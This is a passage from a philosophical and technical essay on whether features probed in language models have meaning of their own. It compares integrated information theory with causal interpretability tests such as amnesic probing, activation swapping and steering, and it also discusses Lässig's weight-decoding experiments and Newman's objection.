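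They apply the same reasoning to an agent's values, goals and intentions, which must be "intrinsically meaningful to the agent itself". On this account, a feed-forward robot could plan a route around an obstacle and still have no goal of its own. Likewise, whatever a language model does with information about nouns would have no meaning for the model itself.

Tononi recently took the distinction further in a *Nature* article with Anil Seth and Ned Block, concluding that AI on silicon is unlikely to become conscious however intelligent it is. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, objects that the article treats every kind of doing as intelligence, so any capacity that cognitive science can measure in an AI counts by definition as intelligence rather than consciousness. Representation, in the sense that matters to researchers who use probes, is such a capacity.

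IIT's verdict may not conflict with the claim that Llama represents nouns. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sort objections to digital consciousness by whether they concern a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithm or its physical implementation, and they place IIT's objection at the level of implementation. The claim about nouns concerns Llama's algorithm, so both could be true. In that case, IIT's verdict gives no reason to reject the noun probe.

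Separating what a system is from what it does creates a problem for the theory. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) imagines tiny machines replacing Tononi's neurons one by one with simulated neurons on an outside computer. At the end, Φ is negligible, but the resulting "Twin Tononi" still insists that he is conscious. Equivalent chains of cause and effect produce these words in the original and the twin, so Shanahan argues that high Φ doesn't help explain why the original says them. A system could in principle calculate its own Φ and report the result, but people don't come to believe they are conscious that way.

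Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) extend the point to content in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. They argue that if IIT is right, neither the level nor the content of consciousness makes any difference to what people report. Those reports then couldn't be trusted, even though IIT's axioms rest on them. IIT's developers reject the premise because they hold that a conscious system is what truly causes its own actions. That doesn't explain why the twin, which lacks that kind of cause, says the same things.

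The problem is serious for IIT's account of meaning because its best example, the account of space, relies on introspection. A feed-forward twin would describe how space feels in the same words without having a grid-like structure, so the description alone is weak evidence for such a structure.

### The cerebellum as a precedent

The cerebellum seems to be a real case of rich information without meaning. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi say that its activity patterns "signify nothing", however much a decoder can recover from them. They attribute this to its wiring, which consists of separate modules with mostly feed-forward connections. For similar reasons, they suspect that activity in much of the prefrontal cortex may mean nothing either.

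On this reasoning, a transformer is like a cerebellum because both hold a great deal of decodable information but lack the loops that IIT requires. But the evidence about the cerebellum also includes patients whose experience hardly changes when surgeons remove it. A transformer can't be tested this way, because it isn't part of a person whose experience could survive its removal. Only the argument from wiring applies to transformers, and the critics dispute that argument.

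Even the evidence that the cerebellum lacks consciousness is limited. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks how Tononi can know that the cerebellum doesn't have its own consciousness, separate from the patient's (*Giulio Tononi and Me*, 2014). If it does, removing the cerebellum might destroy that consciousness without the patient noticing.

People with a damaged cerebellum move clumsily and misjudge timing, so their brains had evidently been using the information it held about movement. The case of the cerebellum is good evidence that a brain can use information without the person feeling anything, but not that the decoded variables were labels imposed by neuroscientists.

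### A conscious grid

The opposite worry is that IIT attributes meaning to systems that have none. *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (Aaronson, 2014) constructs simple systems whose Φ has no upper limit. One of them takes a list of n numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial, and replaces them with the polynomial's values at n points. Every large group of outputs then depends on every large group of inputs, so cutting the system into two large parts always breaks many dependencies. Error-correcting codes on CDs and DVDs use the same operation.

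Aaronson used an early definition of Φ, under which all the cuts tied and Φ had no definite value. Repeating half of the outputs solved this, although it made the system less integrated. If each number can take p values, the modified system has

Φ = (n/2) × log₂ p

which is half of all the information that it can hold. With n around 10¹⁴, Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. Aaronson argues that sparse networks of ordinary logic gates, each connected to only a few others, could achieve much the same.

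Tononi accepted the conclusion in his reply and added that even a flat square grid of XOR gates (which turn on when exactly one of two inputs is on) would be conscious. Aaronson estimated that a grid of n gates has a Φ of about √n, so a million gates would have a Φ of about 1,000. A single row of these gates would have a tiny Φ, however long it was.

Tononi defended this by asking readers to look at a blank wall. His reasoning was much the same as in his later account of space with Haun. A grid has the right causal relations whether its gates are on or off. In Tononi's view, the grid creates space "from its own intrinsic perspective" rather than representing it for an observer.

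Aaronson answers that seeing a wall may feel like something without it feeling like anything to *be* a wall. A rope also looks rich in structure, since every point is to the left or right of every other, yet according to IIT a row of gates has no experience. Aaronson also finds it inconsistent to count the unconscious cerebellum as a success for IIT because people generally agree about it, while dismissing their general agreement that grids are unconscious. The charge is partly fair, because although patients provide some evidence about the cerebellum and nobody has comparable evidence about grids, the theory's defenders have to assume for both systems that no unreported experience exists.

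Barrett and colleagues think the objection is weaker than it looks, because a high Φ need not mean a rich experience. An inactive grid would experience an empty spatial field, with no objects and no sense of time, and this content would never change while the grid stayed inactive. They admit that even this much consciousness is counterintuitive.

If such a grid processed the data from a DVD, an engineer might decode scenes of a film from it. But according to IIT, the grid's connections would give it the structure of extended space whether the data came from a film or a spreadsheet. Aaronson's objection is mainly about consciousness, because someone could accept that the grid has this causal structure and deny that anyone feels it. It would also be an objection to IIT's account of meaning if the theory had to assign the grid a content it plainly lacks, such as "noun", but the theory doesn't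 do that.

Doerig and colleagues describe a construction that bears on IIT's account of meaning. They add a network with loops to a feed-forward system, followed by a feed-forward stage that cancels the looped network's effect on the output. If the looped network had the causal structure that IIT identifies with the smell of ham, the system could report seeing a cat in an experiment while, according to the theory, it smelled ham.

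An engineer could treat Llama the same way, by passing the activations of layer 30 through a device with many loops and then restoring them. Llama would produce the same text. If the device lost no information, a probe could read "noun" from units in it that belong to a complex. The label would meet the membership condition of the test for probed features, even though the engineer chose the device's wiring without regard to language. Only the fit condition could exclude the label, and nobody can yet check fit with a Φ-structure.

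### What experiments have tested

The most successful experiments inspired by IIT send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record the electrical response at the scalp. In deep sleep and under anesthesia, the response stays near the site of the pulse and looks much the same at every electrode. In people who are awake, it spreads and varies more. The perturbational complexity index expresses this variety as a number, and clinicians have used it to assess brain-injured patients.

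Barrett and colleagues find these results encouraging, but equally compatible with weaker versions of IIT and arguably with rival theories. They insist that the index is a proxy for Φ, not an approximation, because an approximation has a known limit on its error. No such limit exists here because Φ isn't defined for a brain. Its formulas need the probability of the next state given the present state alone, but a brain's next state, as usually described, also depends on earlier ones. Averaging over all possible histories doesn't always help, because the average may never converge as the histories get longer.

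This gap affects the theory's claims about meaning as much as its claims about consciousness, since the same probabilities determine the Φ-structure. The index measures only how conscious someone is, so it provides no evidence about what any state means.

A larger test, published in *Nature* by Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, compared IIT with global neuronal workspace theory. Leading proponents of both theories were among the co-authors. The press release, idw's *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025), says the results challenge core assumptions of both. According to the 2026 review *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the researchers used three methods to record brain activity in 256 participants, and the two sides agreed in advance on what would count as failure. IIT's proponents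 had predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronized while a person saw something, but the data did not show this. The workspace theory's prediction of a burst of prefrontal activity when the image disappeared also failed. The researchers did not declare a winner.

Barrett and colleagues point out that the study measured neither integrated information nor a proxy for it. The study tested IIT's predictions about where in the brain consciousness is located and what activity should accompany it, but barely tested the theory's account of meaning. IIT's proponents count another prediction as confirmed, that conscious contents would be easiest to decode from posterior areas. This support is awkward because IIT's developers say that successful decoding doesn't establish meaning.

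The INTREPID consortium is running a more relevant experiment, which tests whether the content of experience differs between when neurons are merely inactive and when researchers have made them unable to respond. IIT predicts a difference, as in the five-unit complex that shrank when one of its units was fixed off. A change in people's experience would support the claim that meaning depends on what units *could* do, while no change would count strongly against it. The comparison can only be approximate, since living neurons are never completely silent.

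*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests of IIT and the workspace theory planned in monkeys and mice. Highfield (2026) reports in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* that the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen argued in *Neuron* that such theories have not been worth the effort.

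Barrett and colleagues are more hopeful, and some of them favor a "weak" IIT, in which researchers look for measures of integration that go along with consciousness in particular experiments, without claiming that experience is identical with a Φ-structure. The existing evidence fits both versions equally well. But weak IIT gives no verdict on a noun probe, because the rule that only a complex has meaning comes from the identity claim, which weak IIT leaves out.

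## Do causal tests already separate used features from imposed labels?

Interpretability researchers usually test whether a probed label belongs to a network by intervening on the activations and measuring the effect on the output. They may remove a property, swap activations between two inputs, or push the activations along a chosen direction. They seldom use IIT for this. The interventions work in networks without loops, so researchers can use them to distinguish between probed labels in an ordinary transformer, where applying IIT would rule out every label.

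### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses the properties that probes can read from it:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Set the activations to zero along the directions that this probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
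4. Let BERT predict words from the altered activations, and measure how much worse it does.

Any removal may do some damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In a second control, they supplied the correct labels again and retrained the output stage, to check that the missing property explained the loss. These are some of their results for BERT's last layer, in percent:

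| Property removed | Probe accuracy (guessing) | BERT before | BERT after | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 (31.8) | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 (13.2) | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase fairly well, but BERT did no worse without this information. BERT may have used it in earlier layers, since removing it from some middle layers somewhat hurt BERT's performance when it had to guess hidden words. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. But six is a small sample, and Belinkov cites a study by Lovering and colleagues in which a network's predictions tended to follow the properties that were easier to extract.

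BERT correctly guessed 57.0% of hidden words from their context. Removing only the distinction between nouns and all other words lowered this to 55.8%, while removing random directions lowered it to between 56.1% and 56.5%. Removing the same distinction for determiners lowered it by almost six points. So BERT's last layer relied on part of speech as a whole, but hardly on whether a word was a noun. Without the part-of-speech information, BERT often put content words where function words belonged, such as "rotate" instead of "and".

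Amnesic probing removes only what a linear probe can find, and it may also remove whatever correlates with the property. The removal procedure in *Amnesic Probing* was also fairly crude. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with two newer ones. In two of three cases, random removal did more damage than the original procedure. Under Elazar and colleagues' rule, that result gives no evidence that the model used the property. Random removal never did more damage than the newer procedures, so the approach seems sound even if some of the early results are unreliable.

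### Swapping activations between inputs

Removal shows that something in the activations matters, and swapping tests a more specific hypothesis about what it does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the example of deciding whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, where the relation is either "same" or "different". The answer is no for AA BC, because only the first pair matches, and yes for AB CD, because neither does.

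A natural algorithm would judge each pair separately, then compare the two judgments. To find out whether a network works this way, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Pick a part of the activations that might hold the judgment about the second pair.
2. Run the network on a source input, such as DE FF, and record that part. If the hypothesis is right, it now holds "same".
3. Run the network on a base input, such as AA BC, but replace that part with the recorded values.
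4. Compare the output with the algorithm's. With "same" for both pairs, the algorithm answers yes, although the correct answer for AA BC is no.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs, and count how often the network and the algorithm agree.

If they always agree, the algorithm is a "causal abstraction" of the network for these interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this as a common standard for interpretability, partly to rule out "just-so" stories with no connection to a model's internal workings.

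Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that learned the task with the two pairs. No set of individual neurons behaved like the two judgments, but the network matched the algorithm after the activations were rotated. They found the rotation with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a set of directions until swapping along them produces the outputs the algorithm predicts. The method can therefore find a feature spread over many neurons, which is difficult with IIT's units.

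### Steering along a direction

Steering doesn't need a second input. A researcher adds a multiple of some direction d to the activations,

h → h + εd

and observes how the output changes. Often the direction comes from a sparse autoencoder, and researchers choose it because its feature tends to be active when the model shows the behavior they care about. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that this is a poor guide to what steering will do.

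In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Setting the top feature in a statistical ranking to zero barely changed this probability. Setting the 23rd-ranked feature to zero raised it to 0.403, although this altered the activations only a quarter as much. This example was chosen after the main analysis, but the overall results are similar. In four combinations of models and autoencoders, the effect implied by a probe was typically tens to hundreds of times larger than the effect calculated from the network itself.

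They make that calculation with the gradient, which gives the change in the output for a tiny change in each activation:

predicted effect = average over prompts of (change made to the activations) · (gradient)

When single features were set to zero, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe. The probe's low scores may be partly because it read only the last position in the text and so predicted no change for features active elsewhere. The gradient is reliable only for small changes, and large steering steps can have effects that differ from its predictions.

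Guo and colleagues also prove that more careful statistics can't solve the problem in general. Ordinary prompts show how a network's output depends on its activations only along the directions that those prompts vary. Two networks could have the same activations and outputs on every prompt, yet respond in opposite ways when their activations are pushed in some other direction. IIT requires interventions for much the same reason.

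### Dormant pathways

Interventions can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ carries the input through to the output. If we run the network on the input 1 but take h₃ from a run on the input 5, the hidden units are (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5. If we instead swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, the hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is again 2·2 + 1 = 5. By this test, the second direction represents the input just as well as h₃ does. But h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ is always zero when the network runs normally. The swap uses the difference in h₁ between the two runs to make h₂ nonzero.

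Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model reads that Mary and John went shopping and that John then gave some milk to someone, whose name it has to supply. The right answer is "Mary", and to find it the model tracks the position of the repeated name. They exchanged this information between sentences and measured how much the model's preference for the correct name declined. At 100%, the preference had disappeared on average:

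| What they swapped | Layer 8 MLP neurons | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations | −8% | 124% |
| One learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| That direction, minus the part that later weights ignore | 14% | 128% |

In the MLP, one direction had a large effect even though swapping the activations of all the neurons had almost none. Most of the direction's effect depended on a component of it that can't influence anything by itself. The paper concludes that the direction activated a dormant pathway. The direction in the residual stream passed this check and several others.

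In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the supposed illusion is an ordinary fact about distributed representations. Swapping along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. They also show that the check can reject a genuine feature. In the three-unit network, h₃ keeps only 20% of its effect once we remove the part that the output weights ignore.

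By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40%, so it looks more genuine than h₃. If we rescale what remains to length one, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, both directions keep their full effect, so neither version of the check picks out h₃. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in such a small network, because rotating the hidden units would swap the roles of the two directions. They argue that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix separate components. Calling a pathway dormant therefore depends on a preferred way of dividing up the network, and IIT has the same difficulty with its units.

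Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest a simpler comparison between the effect of swapping one direction and the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of directions at right angles to one another add up to the effect of the whole state. In the three-unit network, this sum is exact. Swapping the whole state changes the output by 4, to which h₃ contributes 4, the misleading direction another 4, and the third direction, halfway between h₁ and −h₂, contributes −4. A learned direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the other directions together change the output the opposite way.

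The researchers compared the effect of swapping a direction learned by distributed alignment search with the effect of swapping the whole state. They did this at 18,221 places in six small language models, where a place is one part of a sentence at one layer. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. For the verb in one movie review, swapping the whole state at layer 10 moved the model's judgment by 9% of the difference between a good and a bad review, while swapping the learned direction moved it by 86%. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers trained the direction to match the effect of the whole state instead of rewarding larger effects.

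At 4,300 places, the learned direction worked although the whole state had no significant effect of the expected kind. Most of the direction's effects there were small. Tanyel and Ayvaz don't settle the dispute, because such a result could show either where an intervention works or which route the network itself takes. The feature would be the network's own only if the second reading is right. Their comparison takes little compute and requires no fitting to the data, so it seems a sensible minimum requirement for claims of this kind.

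### Any algorithm in any network

Distributed alignment search usually considers only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. One could apply any reversible function to the activations, swap some of the resulting numbers, and reverse the function. They prove that some function of this kind then aligns any network that solves a task with any algorithm for the task. The proof assumes that:

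- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can
- every layer preserves all the information about the input
- each layer has activations that lead to each possible output
- the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers

Roughly, the activations still identify the input, so a complicated enough function can map every swap to activations that produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The function then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

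In practice, too, Sutter and colleagues found functions that perfectly aligned a simple algorithm with Pythia language models that had random weights, on the task with the two names. They could also align it with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. With rotations alone, the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained model with 410 million parameters. These results are for held-out examples, so they don't merely reflect memorized training data. Still, the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a function from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

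A flexible enough alignment can map nearly any algorithm onto a network, just as a flexible enough probe can decode nearly any label. Researchers can restrict both to linear methods, but they need a reason to believe that networks store their features linearly.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and agree that, in a minimal sense, the network implements all of those algorithms. But they deny that all of them explain its behavior, because a good explanation should predict what the network does with inputs that researchers haven't tried. If a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by the algorithm above, the child should also be able to judge pairs of arrows. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which variables located by linear methods helped to predict how models would handle new versions of a task. This gives researchers a testable reason to prefer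 one alignment over another. Researchers still decide which new inputs matter, but the network's behavior determines whether the predictions are correct.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding's three conditions for representation help to compare causal tests with IIT:

| Condition | Causal tests | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A probe measures it before the intervention | Requires information about the system's own past and future states, not about an outside property |
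| Use | Removing or swapping the state changes the output as predicted | Requires a difference within the complex, whatever happens to the output |
| Misrepresentation | A swap can insert a false value and produce the matching error | Not possible without adding reference |

Removing a property from a network's state tests whether the network uses it, but is a weak test of misrepresentation because it leaves the state with no value for the property rather than a wrong one. Swapping in a different value tests misrepresentation better. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines a property as misrepresentable if patching in information about it makes the model more likely to mistake an input for one that has the property. The AA BC example has this form, since the inserted judgment "same" is false and leads to a predictable wrong answer.

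Errors that the network makes by itself are harder to classify. Suppose it judges every pair correctly except one. We might say that it misrepresents this pair as the same, but an algorithm with an exception for that pair would match the network perfectly and contain no error. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation depends on a reason to prefer the simpler but less accurate algorithm. *Use and usability* (2026) makes a similar point about brains. If a car's front and a real face produced indistinguishable activity in the brain's face area, calling the response to the car a mistake would assume that the area's job is to detect faces.

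*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the third condition is unnecessary, because misrepresentation doesn't explain a failure by itself and tying representation to a task makes claims about it less general. But without this condition, it is hard to say what separates a noun feature that is wrong about "waltzes" from an accurate feature for a slightly different category, because the two would have the same activations and effects.

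IIT doesn't allow for such errors because it holds that meanings don't refer to anything outside the system. One could add a rule for what a state refers to. In the environment where two short segments sometimes overlap and look like a segment of three, B1's percept is correct if the state refers to whatever usually triggers it there, since that is an overlap, but mistaken if the state refers to what triggered it in an earlier environment with real segments of three. Whether the percept is an error then depends on facts about the surroundings or the past, which IIT excludes from meaning, and on which of the two rules someone chooses.

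### Effects on the output and effects on the system

Both IIT and the causal tests require interventions because correlation is not enough, but the interventions impose different states. A swap normally uses values that the network produces for some input, although swapping only part of a state can create combinations that never occur naturally. IIT gives equal weight to every state the units could be in, including those that no input produces. A dormant pathway is therefore a source of error when studying how GPT-2 chooses a name, but in IIT a unit that is always silent but could act helps give a state its meaning if it belongs to the complex.

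Causal tests and IIT also measure effects in different places. Causal tests usually measure effects on the output, so unit D from the earlier example passes them because it sends a signal there. IIT excludes D because it sends nothing back to A or B. Conversely, a group of units could influence one another strongly, and have a rich Φ-structure, without affecting the text that a model writes. Interpretability researchers could still study such a group by measuring its effects on other activations, but they would have little reason to call it a feature of the model's language use.

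A feature can pass a causal test even in a network that isn't integrated. Part-of-speech information passed Elazar and colleagues' test in BERT, although BERT has a φ_s of zero when it processes a sentence. Under IIT, this result shows that the information has effects, but not that it means anything to BERT.

A swap can also compare two labels that nearly always agree, which IIT's procedure can't yet do. Suppose a direction in Llama stands either for "noun" or for "word that can close off a phrase that began with *the*". "Dogs" in "the dogs" fits both labels, but "poor" in "the poor" fits only the second. Copying the direction's value from "dogs" to "poor" should change what the model predicts next if the direction stands for "noun", and should change nothing if it stands for the second label. A probe could show whether the two values differ, and the swap would also show whether that difference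 affects the model's predictions.

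## Can content be fixed from within without integration?

Causal tests can show that a network without loops uses a feature, but the researcher still has to propose the label. Under IIT, the network's own connections would determine what a state means, but the states of a network without loops have no meaning. The first claim may hold without the second, since connections could determine what a unit represents even in a network without loops. Francesco Lässig tested this possibility in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*.

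### Reading digits from the weights

The same string of bits can be a picture or a piece of music, depending on the program that opens it. Lässig contrasts this with a brain state in which someone sees a red square, which could not equally well be a state of seeing a green triangle. The ambiguity of a representation R is then the uncertainty about its interpretation I that remains for someone who knows R:

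ambiguity = H(I|R)

R's ambiguity is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, if it could stand for any of ten digits with equal probability, and zero if it could stand for only one.

Lässig used small networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Each has 784 input neurons (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 50 neurons each, and ten output neurons (one per digit). Lässig used 1,000 untrained networks, 1,000 trained in the standard way, and 1,000 trained with dropout, which switched off a random 20% of the hidden neurons at each training step. Dropout barely affected how well the networks classified digits.

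The task was to work out which digit each output neuron stood for after Lässig had shuffled them:

1. Take the 50 incoming weights of each output neuron.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the weights of every pair of output neurons, which gives a 10-by-10 table.
3. Average the tables of five other networks whose output neurons are in a known order.
4. Try all 3,628,800 orders of the shuffled neurons, and keep the one whose table is closest to this average.

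No images pass through the network during these steps. Lässig also trained a small transformer to do the same job from the tables of 800 networks, and used the same kind of decoder to find where each input neuron's pixel lies in the image:

| Training of the network | Digit, by matching | Digit, by trained decoder | Pixel's distance from the center (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 100% | 75% | 0.695 |
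| Standard | 38% | 25% | 0.844 |
| None | 12% | 10% | −0.008 |

Guessing would identify 10% of the digits. Two networks can classify digits equally well even though the weights of one identify its output neurons far more clearly. In the standard networks, the correct order fitted only slightly better than many wrong ones. Lässig suggests that dropout makes similar digits share hidden neurons, which makes each digit's relations to the others more distinctive. The perfect score comes from only ten test networks, but matching also worked well between networks with different hidden layers.

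The result for pixels is weaker than it looks. The decoder recovered only each pixel's distance from the center, and most pixels share their distance with at least seven others. Part of its success may come from the blank margins of the images. If a pixel is always blank, its weights keep their random initial values during training, so a decoder could recognize many outer pixels by those weights. Lässig converts the R² of 0.844 into a reduction in ambiguity of at least 65%, but this percentage depends on measuring distance in standard deviations. If distance were measured in pixels, the same R² would give about 33%.

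These networks have no loops, so their φ_s is zero and, according to IIT, none of their states has a meaning. Lässig claims only that the networks meet a condition that conscious representations would also have to meet, not that the networks are conscious. If the weights determine what the output neurons represent, content of this kind doesn't require integration.

### Where the names come from

One could object that the matching procedure is itself an outside decoder. Lässig replies that a picture format is an arbitrary convention, whereas the procedure finds a pattern that the networks already share. The procedure found almost nothing in the untrained networks, which supports this reply.

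The names of the digits, however, come from the five reference networks, not from the pattern. If someone swapped the names "3" and "7" in all five, the matching would work just as well and would swap the names in every test network. The weights establish that a neuron occupies the same place in one network as certain neurons do in others. To conclude that it stands for "3", somebody has to know what one of those other neurons stands for.

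The reply would also justify any successful noun probe, which likewise finds a pattern in the network and applies it to new cases. Low ambiguity also doesn't rule out arbitrary labels. Anyone who can identify a neuron's digit also knows whether the digit's English name contains the letter "e" (all do except two, four and six). In the dropout networks, this label would have zero ambiguity, just like the digit itself. Those networks had also learned to output digits, so there was little doubt that their output neurons distinguished them, whereas Llama was not trained to output parts of speech.

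Lässig concedes that the experiments measured something narrower than the definition, H(I|R,C), where C is the context. The context includes the facts that R comes from a neural network, that the network learned to classify digits, and that the question is which digit a neuron stands for. On average, extra knowledge can only reduce uncertainty:

H(I|R,C) ≤ H(I|R)

A representation can therefore be unambiguous to someone who knows the context and highly ambiguous to someone who doesn't. Lässig considers this a practical limitation, because a decoder can also recover some of the context from the weights. It could tell networks trained on digits from networks trained on pictures of clothing, with 99.8% accuracy for dropout networks and 84.3% for standard ones. Lässig suggests that a decoder trained on many kinds of networks might infer the rest. But that decoder would still learn its labels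 from networks that somebody had labeled.

Researchers could try something similar on language models by training probes for the 17 parts of speech on several models, measuring the angles between the 17 directions, and checking whether the angles alone identify the noun direction in a new model. If they did, the arrangement would probably not be an accident of one model. The experiment would need a stricter control than Lässig's, because the weights of an untrained digit classifier have never been exposed to digits, whereas a probe on a language model with random weights still learns from English. Similar angles could then come from the text and the part-of-speech tags rather than from anything the models had learned.

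### Symmetry

When Lässig used only two of the ten output neurons, matching did no better than guessing. The table for two neurons contains a single similarity, which stays the same if the neurons trade places, so it can't distinguish them.

Mathematicians call such a change an automorphism, which Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, define as a structure-preserving mapping from a structure to itself. Suppose the automorphisms of a structure can move a unit to any of m places, counting its own. If all these places were equally likely to begin with, the structure alone leaves an ambiguity of at least

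log₂ m bits

For two neurons, that is 1 bit. Larger tables are less likely to have symmetries, and Lässig's accuracy rose steadily from chance with two neurons to ten times chance with all ten.

The structures IIT describes can be symmetrical too. When both units of the copying pair are on, exchanging A and B leaves the Φ-structure unchanged, so the structure doesn't distinguish "A is on" from "B is on". A uniform grid with all its units off has the same structure as its mirror image. Such a grid might account for the experience of extended space, but its structure alone wouldn't determine which side is left. IIT's defenders could accept this and say that an empty visual field has no left side of its own.

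### Newman's objection

A structure without symmetries gives every unit a unique place, but that may not be enough to give that unit a content. The mathematician Max Newman raised a version of this problem against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we can know only the structure of the external world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts and not what the parts or relations are like in themselves. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that we would then know almost nothing about that world.

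One of Newman's examples is a group of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, and D knows A. The relation "knows" arranges them in a ring. But any four objects, such as four coins, can form a ring, because we can list the pairs and call their members "related". So the claim that *some* relation arranges four objects in a ring means only that there are four of them. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that the claim follows from logic and the number of objects, so observation could discover only the number. Newman concluded that a claim about structure is informative only if it concerns "a given, definite, relation".

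Lässig's claim meets this standard because it is about a specific relation, the cosine similarity between incoming weights, and the untrained networks show that it could have been false. IIT's description of a physical system also uses a definite relation, since interventions reveal which units influence which. The problem comes when IIT identifies the resulting structure with an experience. Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, points out that IIT defines a Φ-structure mathematically but doesn't specify what its parts are like to experience. If the identification means only that some relation among the qualities of an experience has this form, it is true of any experience with the right number of qualities. David Chalmers calls translating Φ-structures into descriptions of experience IIT's "Rosetta Stone problem".

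Kleiner thinks Newman's problem can be solved by a stricter definition that requires the relation itself to correspond to something in the experience. For example, a map of colors describes an experience only if its distances are degrees of similarity that the person experiences. Other answers that Kleiner reviews also go beyond bare structure. One appeals to relations of space and time that the sense organs carry over from the world into the brain, and another holds that only some relations are natural enough to count.

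For a probed feature, the objection means that "the network's own structure" is too vague to determine content. A researcher has to specify a relation, such as the angle between two directions or the influence of one unit on another, and then explain what links a position in that structure to the word "noun". The fit condition in the test derived from IIT left this second step unresolved.

### States defined by what could follow

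Kanai and Ma, who defended the possibility of conscious simulations, have also proposed a way to identify a system's states without naming them. In *Canonical Functionalism* (2026), they first fix what counts as the system's input and output. They then treat two internal states as the same functional state if both would produce the same outputs after every possible sequence of future inputs. Merging these states leaves a smaller machine, which they call the canonical functional structure. Its form depends on what the system would do, not on how its states are labeled.

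Their example is a machine with four states, a, b, c and d. It outputs "even" in a and b, and "odd" in c and d. An input of 0 switches it between a and b, or between c and d. An input of 1 switches it between a and c, or between b and d.

If the machine starts in state a, its output shows whether it has received an even or an odd number of 1s. States a and b produce the same outputs whatever inputs follow, and so do c and d. The four states therefore merge into two.

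The merger removes a distinction that a probe could read. The original machine is in state a or c whenever it has received an even number of 0s, and in b or d otherwise, so a probe for "even number of 0s" would be 100% accurate. But the label corresponds to nothing in the merged machine, because the number of 0s never affects the output. In this example, the method rules out a decodable but unused feature without calculating any integrated information.

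But the answer depends on the interface. If an engineer attached a second output that was on in states a and c and off in states b and d, no states would merge and the label would pass, even though the original mechanism had not changed.

In a language model, the natural inputs are tokens and the natural outputs are probabilities for the next token. A label would pass if any two texts that the model treats alike, whatever text follows them, always share that label. This requirement is weak because a model's predictions normally depend on the word it has just read. The word determines whether the letter "e" appears in it, so the label "contains the letter 'e'" would probably pass along with "noun". Merging only texts that the model treats exactly alike would also achieve little in a large model, where two different texts rarely lead to exactly the same probabilities. Kanai and Ma acknowledge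 that real applications will need approximations.

A system without loops can have the same canonical structure as one with loops, as long as the two always behave alike. So can a lookup table. In their paper on simulation, Kanai and Ma call this version incomplete for a theory of consciousness, because it ignores the mechanisms inside. They therefore add internal interventions and measurements. Suppose a circuit stores two bits, x and y, and updates them by these rules:

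next x = y

next y = x, flipped if the input is 1

In a circuit with loops, one register holds y at every step, and an engineer can fix its value for as long as necessary. An unfolded circuit has a different component for y at each step, so the engineer would have to fix many components to get the same effect. Kanai and Ma conclude that the circuits have different internal structures but leave open whether the difference matters to consciousness. Their conclusion depends on which interventions are "admissible", because the difference might disappear if a coordinated change to many components counted as one intervention.

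Their approach suits probes better than IIT does in one respect. They allow a unit to be a mixture of physical elements, such as a weighted sum, and they don't assume that only one level of description can count. The direction a noun probe finds could therefore itself be a unit.

### Has the observer only moved?

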